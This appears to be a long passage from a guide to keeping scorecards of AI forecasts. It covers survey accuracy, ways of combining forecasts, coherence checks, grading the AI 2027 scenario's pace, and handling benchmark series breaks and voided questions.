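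| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% | Yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% | Void (category removed) | – |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% | Yes | – |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. But the intervals were all for the same seven outcomes, and the percentage differed greatly between benchmarks and revenue. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after writing its analysis, and doesn't say whether it recalculated the 77%.

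Benchmarks were easier to forecast partly because respondents could extrapolate from published scores. Forecasts for Cybench were far too low, partly because some respondents didn't use that data. Some judged by how hard the tasks looked, and others expected companies to keep high scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high because respondents expected companies to train for the test and scores to climb quickly toward the maximum. The RE-Bench forecast looks close to the actual result, but this is uncertain because the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher.

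The survey's outdated baseline explains only part of the error in the revenue forecasts, because revenue also grew far more than the doubling or tripling that many respondents had assumed. Epoch AI found little sign that respondents had predicted the year's total revenue instead of the annualised figure. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total. Cotra did misread the question, but concluded that this hadn't affected her forecast of $17 billion because she had reached it by multiplying the baseline.

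Respondents made a different kind of mistake on biological and related risks. OpenAI's framework set the level at "high" if a model could help an expert develop a new threat or meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents focused on the first condition, which they correctly judged to be hard, and underestimated how much models would help novices. They may also have expected OpenAI to avoid raising the level, although this doesn't explain why they did better on its other risk categories.

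The median forecasts for the three OpenAI questions that resolved have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Two of the three medians were on the right side of 50%, but the one confident miss raised the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill.

Respondents who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else underestimated how fast customers would spend money on AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The best-known forecasters of fast progress were not uniformly accurate either. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo's worst result relative to other respondents was on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

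### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

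On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months left before the question closes on 31 December. If 80% horizons doubled every four months, they would reach about 12 hours by then. Because of METR's switch to new tasks in November, the institute may have to decide which results count. People who answered in the survey's last three days could have seen the Mythos figure, which also complicates scoring.

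The panel had underestimated a benchmark before. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. One commenter pointed out that the test had just 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low, but only by about three problems.

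Some of the panel's figures are also easy to misreport. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Treating both medians as one person's forecast, which is only an approximation, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. A scorecard that listed "50% by 2050" would overstate it. The panel also uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

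The institute asked what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, then wrongly reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. The institute later changed the wording of its report.

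Researchers can ask a panel of the same people the same question again, so changes in the averages needn't come from changes in who answers. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

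### Combining several forecasters

A keeper with several forecasts can show them all, combine them, or do both. Suppose three people give an event 1%, 10% and 40%. The median is 10% and the mean is 17%. The remaining common method, pooled odds, converts each probability to odds, takes their geometric mean and converts the result back:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

The odds are 1:99, 1:9 and 2:3, and their geometric mean is about 0.091, which corresponds to a probability of 8%.

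Extreme answers affect the methods differently. If the lowest forecast were 0.01% instead of 1%, the median would stay at 10% and the mean would hardly change, but pooling the odds would give only 2%. That sensitivity is appropriate if the forecaster has good reason to be nearly certain, but harmful if she entered the number carelessly. The median is a sensible default for a small scorecard because one careless answer can't move it far.

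Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A scorecard can include both rules as extra forecasters, so that readers can check whether the human forecasters do better.

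More forecasters are not always better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots scored 0.26 points below a team of professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Copying can also make a group less diverse than it looks. *The copier line* reports that one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so averaging them with the market would count nearly the same opinion twice.

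A combined number also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation means variance, the panel's combined distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. A range that shows only a typical expert's uncertainty would therefore be too narrow, so the scorecard should show the spread of experts' answers beside the median.

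### Checking rows for coherence

Some combinations of probabilities can't all be right, and a keeper can find them before any outcome is known. The simplest check is that a higher threshold or an earlier deadline can't have a higher probability than a lower or later one. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money market, gave a 71% chance of a horizon above 16 hours, 53% above 20 hours, 45% above 21 and 23% above 32. These numbers pass the check, whereas 45% above 20 hours and 50% above 21 would have failed it. They also imply a median between 20 and 21 hours, somewhat below Cotra's 24, and a 48% chance of a horizon between 16 and 32 hours.

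A forecaster's probabilities for different scenarios should also be consistent with her overall probability. The forecaster in the earlier worked example gave the fast path a 30% chance, and put the chance of a hit at 60% on that path and 20% on the slow one. Her overall chance of a hit must be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. If she enters 50% in the probability field, she has to change at least one of the numbers.

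Forecasts for related signposts can also be checked against each other, though less strictly. In January, Cotra forecast that the Epoch index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. By the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, that rise implies three doublings, from 4 hours and 49 minutes to about 39 hours. Her median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours. The two forecasts could still be consistent, because the rule of thumb refers to 80% horizons and different models held the two records. But whoever keeps the record could ask her whether she expected the relationship to change.

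The same check shows that the expert panel's median forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expects an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gives a 50% chance that it will reach 8 hours by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings. Even if the horizon reached 8 hours on the first day of 2030, each doubling would take about 29 months, compared with about four months recently. Medians of separate questions can come from different people, so no single expert need hold this view. Asking the experts why they expect such a slowdown would still be worthwhile, because some may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

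Forecasts of extreme events are especially worth checking, since few people have good intuitions about small probabilities. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated in 2026 and a 5% chance that AI would surpass the best human experts in every domain that year. She expected superhuman AI to come mainly from automated research. If that were the only way it could happen, her numbers would imply that automated research had a 50% chance of leading to superhuman AI before the year ended. A forecaster who finds 50% too high should revise one of the two original probabilities.

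### Whose forecasts to show

AI company employees know about models that the public hasn't seen, but their employers benefit if investors and customers expect rapid progress. Many of their public claims also lack a definition or a date, so being wrong has few consequences for them. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the expert panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This doesn't show who is right, especially since the panel has underestimated benchmark results. A record keeper can include company forecasts if they are specific enough to score and carry the forecaster's affiliation.

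Forecasters' probabilities should be compared on matching questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The events and deadlines differ, so part of this large gap may reflect the questions.

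Superforecasters have strong general records. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their record on AI is weaker. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, domain experts more so. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expect more of technology in general, which happened to be right in this case.

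Markets update quickly and give traders a reason to correct prices they think are wrong. But prices in small markets can depend on a few people. Astral Codex Ten also complains that markets cover a limited range of questions and that people exploit the wording of resolution criteria. Competitions with prize money don't always encourage honest forecasts. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely may do better to say 95%, because that gives them a better chance of finishing first if the event happens. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, weakens this incentive by dividing its prize money in proportion to points.

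AI systems are now serious competitors to all of these groups. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best systems were about level with superforecasters. Good Judgment had disputed earlier claims of parity in spring, noting that three of the four Google DeepMind models above the superforecaster median in March had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasters, but its warning about small samples is sound. Wilson's later comparison found no statistically significant difference between the best bots and professional forecasters, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

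AI forecasts are cheap enough for a keeper to update every row daily, which no human panel could do. But according to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. A keeper who relies on the conditional probabilities of a hit on the fast and slow paths should therefore still ask people for them.

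A practical table shows one company forecast, one outside panel forecast and one market or AI forecast in separate columns, all for the same question and date. The keeper can then score each column as the questions resolve. Good scores on these questions won't be enough to establish whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

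## Combining the rows into one reading of pace

When a scorecard shows revenue ahead of target, benchmarks behind it and compute roughly on time, most readers will ask whether AI as a whole is moving faster or slower than expected. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. That number depends on how the group converted each row into a pace and how it averaged the results.

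### The pace multiplier

The conversion is a division of one length of time by another:

pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%, of the scenario's pace.

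Eli Lifland later gave the group's figure for this row as 44%. The two results are compatible because the dates name only a month, which is too imprecise for such a short deadline. Counting from 1 April, it is three months to the end of June and six to the start of October, a ratio of 50%. Counting from 30 April, it is one month to the start of June and six to the end of October, a ratio of 17%. The same imprecision would hardly matter for a target two years away.

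When the actual value differs from the target, the keeper can find when the scenario reaches the actual value and compare how long each took to get there. *AI 2027* gives the leading company $18 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and $55 billion a year later. OpenAI had about $20 billion at the end of 2025. At a constant growth rate, the scenario reaches $20 billion about 10.1 months after the start of April 2025. OpenAI took nine months, so the pace was about 113%. Lifland says revenue and valuation averaged 80% in the group's grading, which implies 116% for revenue.

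Dividing the observed value by the scenario's value would be misleading for anything that grows exponentially. If the scenario's time horizons double every four months, an actual horizon half as long as the scenario's is only four months behind. Two years into the scenario, that is a pace of 83% (20 months of progress in 24), whereas dividing the horizons would give 50%.

The multiplier can also jump when a quantity changes in steps. A private company's official valuation, for example, changes only when investors buy shares, so a single funding round can move a row from slow to nearly on schedule. Reuters puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion, and the scenario has a company reaching $1 trillion in April. Interpolating between the scenario's figures gives a pace of 88%, up from 33% five months earlier.

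### What went into the 65%

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions and used data up to the end of 2025. It therefore left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, though the AI Futures Project doubted they would have changed the result much. "Uplift" in the table means the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research as a whole, which is broader than coding uplift.

| Area | Finding | Pace |
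|---|---|---|
| Revenue and valuation | Revenue slightly ahead, valuation well behind | 80% on average |
| Coding time horizon | On schedule against the model's central forecast, slower than the misdrawn curve | 104% or 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% against a target of 85% | Behind |
| Uplift | About the same at the end of 2025 as the group's original estimate for the start | 17% |
| Compute | Mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run | Near 100% for most rows |

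The group first combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so compute has 47% of the weight in that mean. The group preferred the lower figures because it is less uncertain about how much compute there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it, and because it can track capability directly.

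That is a good reason, especially since compute rows tend to move together, but someone who thinks compute drives nearly all progress could defend 84%. An invented grading with a similar mix of rows shows how much the method matters. It has seven compute rows at 100%, four benchmark rows at 50%, two rows for revenue and valuation at 80%, and two uplift rows at 20%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 rows | 73% |
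| Median of the 15 rows | 80% |
| Mean of the four categories | 63% |
| Median of the four categories | 65% |
| Mean of the categories, with uplift counted twice | 54% |
| Mean of the categories, without uplift | 77% |
| Mean of the categories, without compute | 50% |

All seven results come from the same readings.

Averaging also assumes that speed in one area can make up for slowness in another. If automated research needs both chips and research skill, and the chips arrive on time but the skill arrives two years late, then automated research is two years late, even though the average delay is one year.

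A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading gave an example, quoting a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of transformative AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% and 243-fold at 200%. A grading of her inputs would have had two good rows out of three, even though the forecast was far off.

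Graders can disagree about a single row before anyone averages the rows. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check, reports 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in late September and calls the scenario's prediction "remarkably close". The AI Futures Project, using a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, found progress on the same benchmark surprisingly slow. A score of 82% covers 77% of the distance from the scenario's starting point to its target, and 74.5% covers 19%. The independent check lists Opus 4.1 at 80%, probably because the two used results from different test set-ups.

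### The dispute over uplift

Uplift had the lowest score, at 17% of the predicted level, and caused the most argument. One critic considered it the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario's rapid progress in 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development. He thought the 65% mainly reflected other measures, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the critic had misread the 17%, which compares times and does not directly measure the level of uplift. It was so low mainly because they had graded progress against their original estimate for early 2025, which they had since lowered because of METR's trial. Kokotajlo said that uplift was rising about as fast as expected, from a lower start. The figure is easy to misread, and even Lifland's reply described progress as 17% slower than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%.

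Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in ten months. New evidence then shows that it really started at 1.14, and after ten months it has reached 1.32. The scenario reached 1.32 after one month, so the pace multiplier is 10%. But uplift rose by 0.18, compared with 0.20 in the scenario, so it grew 90% as fast. At 10% of the scenario's pace, uplift would take 100 months to reach 1.5, but at its actual rate of growth it would take 20.

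The critic is right that a lower starting point matters, because the scenario's later events depend on high uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that 17% is a poor guide to how fast uplift is growing. When a keeper revises a baseline after publication, the row should therefore give both the multiplier and the growth rate from the corrected baseline.

This row also rests on educated guesses, as Lifland acknowledged. Weighting the rows by importance might give uplift the most weight, but weighting them by data quality would give it the least.

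### From pace to a date

A keeper can turn the multiplier into a forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar:

forecast date = start of the scenario + (months the scenario allowed ÷ pace)

*AI 2027* depicts a takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. The takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 51 months, in July 2029. The AI Futures Project also gives late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages from its grading would have given different dates.

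| Pace | Average it comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest result by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | Headline | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the end of the takeoff by 18 months, and all four rows assume a constant pace. The February grading had only nine months of data. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events had covered about six months of the scenario, so they were three months behind. If they stayed three months behind, the takeoff would end in about April 2028. The July 2029 date assumes that the delay keeps growing in proportion to the time elapsed, and nine months of data can't show which will happen.

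A bigger problem is that most of the scenario's progress in 2027 comes from AI systems that improve AI, a process that had barely begun in 2025. The rows graded so far mostly measure chips, money and benchmark scores from before that process mattered. One reader objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the first right doesn't support the second. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 could become much faster or slower relative to the scenario once AI does most of the research.

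The group also expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When it adjusted for this with its own model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about six months later at the start and a year later at the end. That model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which would shorten the takeoff.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland simply adopted the stretched calendar as a forecast. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

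In August 2026, the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it combined them. It calculated that an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both dates fit a milestone about 20 months into the scenario, so a pace of 70% to 90% would bring it between about February and September 2027. Kokotajlo relied mainly on other methods and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of this one.

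The 65% and 75% figures each average the whole period since April 2025, so a rise from one to the other implies a larger rise in the recent pace. If the rows had stayed the same, reality would have covered about 6 months of the scenario in the first 9 months and 12 in the first 16, which is a pace of about 88% in the seven months between the gradings. But the group changed several rows between the gradings, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI.

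### Status labels and their denominators

Instead of averaging, many trackers count status labels. An independent tracker of *AI 2027*, run by a consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions. AI agents collect the evidence each week, and he approves every change of status himself. In the spring of 2026, the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
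| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Of the 53 predictions, 27 (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the 13 "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. A supporter of the scenario could therefore accurately quote 87%, and a critic 51%.

Leaving out untestable predictions is reasonable, as long as the keeper discloses it. Leaving out "emerging" ones is riskier, because a keeper who hesitates to mark a prediction as behind may leave it as "emerging". Reporting a range that includes them is better. Of the 44 testable predictions, 27 (61%) would be on schedule if all 13 emerging ones turned out to be behind, and 40 (91%) would be if all 13 turned out to be on schedule.

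The consultant described his 51% as broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's 65%, but the two figures measure different things. If every event in a scenario took 10% longer than planned, the pace would be 91%, yet no prediction would have come true on time. Most predictions in a tracker could also be on schedule while a few were years late.

A "confirmed" label can also hide how late a prediction came true. In a reply to a reader, the consultant called the scenario's 65% target for OSWorld "basically confirmed, just late". He thought AI had plausibly passed 85% on SWE-bench Verified 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 deadline. If that deadline fell three months after publication, progress on this row was only 20% to 23% of the predicted pace. A "confirmed" label should therefore include the date the prediction came true.

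Some predictions are also too easy to count for much. *AI 2027* says the leading company will have a written specification of how its models should behave. The AI Futures Project counts this as correct but points out that it was already true when the scenario came out. A tracker can raise its success rate by adding more predictions like this.

The total also hides what the consultant considers the most important result, that most of the capability predictions were late while several about safety, security and government were early. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario has an AI do this. Someone preparing for cyberattacks would learn more from the security rows alone than from the 51%.

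### When the verdict depends on the reading

Edison's scorecard for *Situational Awareness* has only eight predictions, so a single verdict can change its overall result. Edison graded three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and judged it too early to grade the other two. Of the four graded as on track or wrong, 75% are on track.

The one wrong prediction is that open-source AI would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. Edison estimated that by mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner meant only that the best models would stay closed, and they have. Edison chose the broader reading because he thinks a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the essay that way. The essay's policy advice also depends on the broader reading, since locking down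 a model's secrets gains little if a similar model can be downloaded months later.

This rule is sensible, and Edison states it openly, but the verdict depends on it. Under the narrow reading, all four graded predictions would be on track. One reader accepted that the prediction was a miss but not that it was a clear one, because investors were still betting heavily on closed models. Edison agreed that open models could thrive even if closed ones kept a lasting advantage. The row therefore contains two claims, which a keeper could grade separately.

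Edison also says the verdict would return to "open" if the gap widens beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, or if developers find a lasting way to stop others from copying their models' abilities and much of the open models' performance turns out to have come from such copying. The first condition is demanding. If the gap grew from six months to 15, the prediction would still be graded as wrong, even though open models would have fallen much further behind.

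Edison also discusses two predictions outside the table, one about AI revenue and one about a shocking leap in ability, and considers neither a success so far. If both counted as misses, three of six decided predictions would be on track. Aschenbrenner's success rate is therefore 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how the table is read and which predictions are counted.

### What to publish beside the number

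A single number is worth publishing even though there are many ways to change it, because readers will otherwise make up their own. In the comments on the February grading, one person posted an estimate of 70% from GPT-5.4 Pro, and another said he would have guessed 75% to 80%. Neither gave a formula that others could apply to the same rows. The AI Futures Project gave one for its 65%, so readers could see that it had given compute less weight and argue for a different figure. A number is also easier to check later than a phrase such as "somewhat behind schedule", and averaging many rows limits the effect of an error in any one of them.

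The number should come after the rows and the category results, with a range from other reasonable weightings. For the invented grading, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pace since the start | 63% (mean of four categories) |
| By category | Compute 100%, revenue and valuation 80%, benchmarks 50%, uplift 20% |
| Range across methods | 50% (without compute) to 80% (median of rows) |
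| Rows left out | None |
| Data up to | 31 December 2025 |

The keeper should choose the categories and weights before seeing the readings. If the weights have to change later, the keeper can publish the result under both the old and new weights. When the range includes 100%, the keeper should note in the entry that it's unclear from the rows whether reality is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

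## Updating the scorecard over time

The AI Futures Project's estimate of pace rose from about 65% in February 2026 to roughly 70–90% in August, but the group also changed its list of rows in between. Whoever updates a scorecard has to record changes to the scorecard separately from developments in AI.

### A procedure for each update

1. Set the update dates in advance. A small scorecard might take new readings monthly, review forecasts and verdicts quarterly, and change its list of rows once a year.
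2. Keep a frozen copy of every original row, with its wording, baseline, target and first probability.
3. Give each reading two dates, one for the day it describes and one for the day its source published it.
4. Enter every change in a public log, with the old value, the new value, the reason and the kind of change.
5. Recalculate everything that depends on the changed value, including averages, charts and text.
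6. Publish on the set date even if nothing has changed.

Updating on a schedule records the quiet months that a keeper would miss by updating only after big news. If something important happens between scheduled updates, the keeper can put a warning beside the affected row without changing the verdict. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried such a warning from 11 May 2026, after an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Corrected scores came out a month later.

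Frozen copies help because even forecasters can lose track of their own forecasts. In February, the AI Futures Project wrote that its scenario has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. In a later discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said the scenario's figure was $3 trillion for December 2026. Both figures may be right for different months, so each row of the scorecard needs a single number with a single date.

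| Kind of change | Example | What the keeper does |
|---|---|---|
| New data | METR added a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May 2026 | Adds a reading |
| Revised old data | METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026 | Replaces all affected readings and archives the old ones |
| New measure | METR moved to a larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026 | Starts a new series |
| Changed opinion | Kokotajlo lowered a probability from 25% to 23% in August 2026 | Adds a forecast and leaves the readings alone |

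The last example concerns the chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. When the AI Futures Project published its update, one reader asked in the comments why the figure had fallen when stronger models were coming out, and another dismissed the change as meaningless. A one-line reason in the log would have answered both. The first reader also found that two pages of the group's forecasting site gave different dates for a superhuman AI researcher, June 2028 and November 2028. The pages may have calculated the dates differently, but readers had no way to know.

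Corrections can also miss other copies of a figure on the same page. When Epoch AI raised the 2025 survey's OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, it changed the table but left the old figure in the appendix. Generating every table and chart from one data file prevents most such errors, but someone still has to check the prose.

### Series breaks and splicing

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a typical series break. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of the rest, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this mattered much less. Because METR retested 14 of its 33 models, whoever keeps the scorecard can compare old and new estimates for the same model. The table shows 50% time horizons, in minutes, for seven of the retested models.

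| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Splicing means converting old readings to the new scale by using such an overlap:

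spliced value = old reading × average of (new ÷ old) over the overlap

The two GPT-4 estimates fell by about half, while the five estimates for models from 2025 rose by 23% on average, so the new tasks make growth look faster. METR's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks changed. The geometric mean, which is the right average for ratios, is 0.96 for the seven ratios of new to old estimates. Multiplying the whole series by 0.96 would hide the effect of the new tasks on growth.

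A splice is safer for models close to those in the overlap. METR's January table has no new estimate for Claude Opus 4.1, whose old horizon was 114 minutes. Multiplying by 1.23, the average ratio of new to old estimates for the 2025 models, gives 140 minutes. The smallest and largest ratios among those models give 122 and 177 minutes, so the keeper should publish that range and label the value as spliced.

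METR also drew a trend from 2019 that joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones without rescaling. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days, so someone keeping the scorecard who looked only at this long trend would have missed the break.

When the ratio varies as much as it does here, or there is no overlap, it is better to restart the baseline. The keeper closes the old row with its last reading and opens a new one with the first reading on the new measure. The target also has to change. If the old target was four times GPT-5's horizon, or 552 minutes, the equivalent on the new tasks is 856 minutes, and leaving it at 552 would make it much easier to hit. Forecasters then need to give new probabilities, because their old ones were about a different test.

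According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. METR's March correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. Because the tasks and the models' answers had not changed, METR could recalculate past results and did not need to splice the old series to a new one. A scorecard keeper who compares a baseline copied in February with a reading copied in April would understate growth.

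Epoch AI handled a larger correction by keeping two series. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June it corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores rose across the board but model rankings stayed similar. In the hardest tier, 19 of 50 problems were faulty. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a model that solved all the others would have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one.

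The old scores remain online at Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, with version numbers and a dated log. The log shows how to limit the disruption from smaller changes. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one problem, it regraded the stored answers. When it found an error in the wording of another, it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. When it gave models ten times as many tokens, it issued a new version number and retested some recent strong models.

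The US Census question on AI use has no such overlap. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The new wording asks about any business function, including marketing, administration and finance. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the measured share jumped from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the new wording. From December to May the share ranged from 17% to 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have doubled in about half a year. A target of 15% by the end of 2025, written for the old question, would have appeared to be met because the wording changed.

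Splicing these figures into one series would require a guess. If the old question gave 5% in some earlier year, multiplying by 1.7 turns it into 8.5%, while adding seven points turns it into 12%. Nobody knows which is closer, because firms weren't asked the new question that year. On his dashboard, the writer Dror Poleg plots the two wordings as separate series and explains the jump beside them, which is safer.

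The warning signs of these breaks are a sudden jump shared by many models or firms, a new version number, and a change in the number of tasks or the text of a question. The scorecard's keeper can check for the last two automatically at each update.

### Measures that disappear

The organisers of the 2025 AI forecasting survey voided its question on OpenAI's persuasion risk level because there was no longer a level to raise. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI now handles the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

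The same update reduced OpenAI's risk levels to two, High and Critical. Two other survey questions asked whether a risk would rise from low to medium. The organisers resolved both as "yes", but a similar question written after April would have referred to a level that no longer existed.

Voided questions could bias the scorecard because the company chooses when to drop a category. If companies tended to drop categories just before a risk level rose, voiding would remove the questions that were about to resolve as "yes". OpenAI's stated reason for dropping persuasion was that a tracked risk should meet five criteria, including being measurable and severe. Outsiders can't tell whether persuasion would have reached "high", so the question shouldn't count as a hit or a miss. The scorecard should show the void beside the hits and misses, with the forecast still visible.

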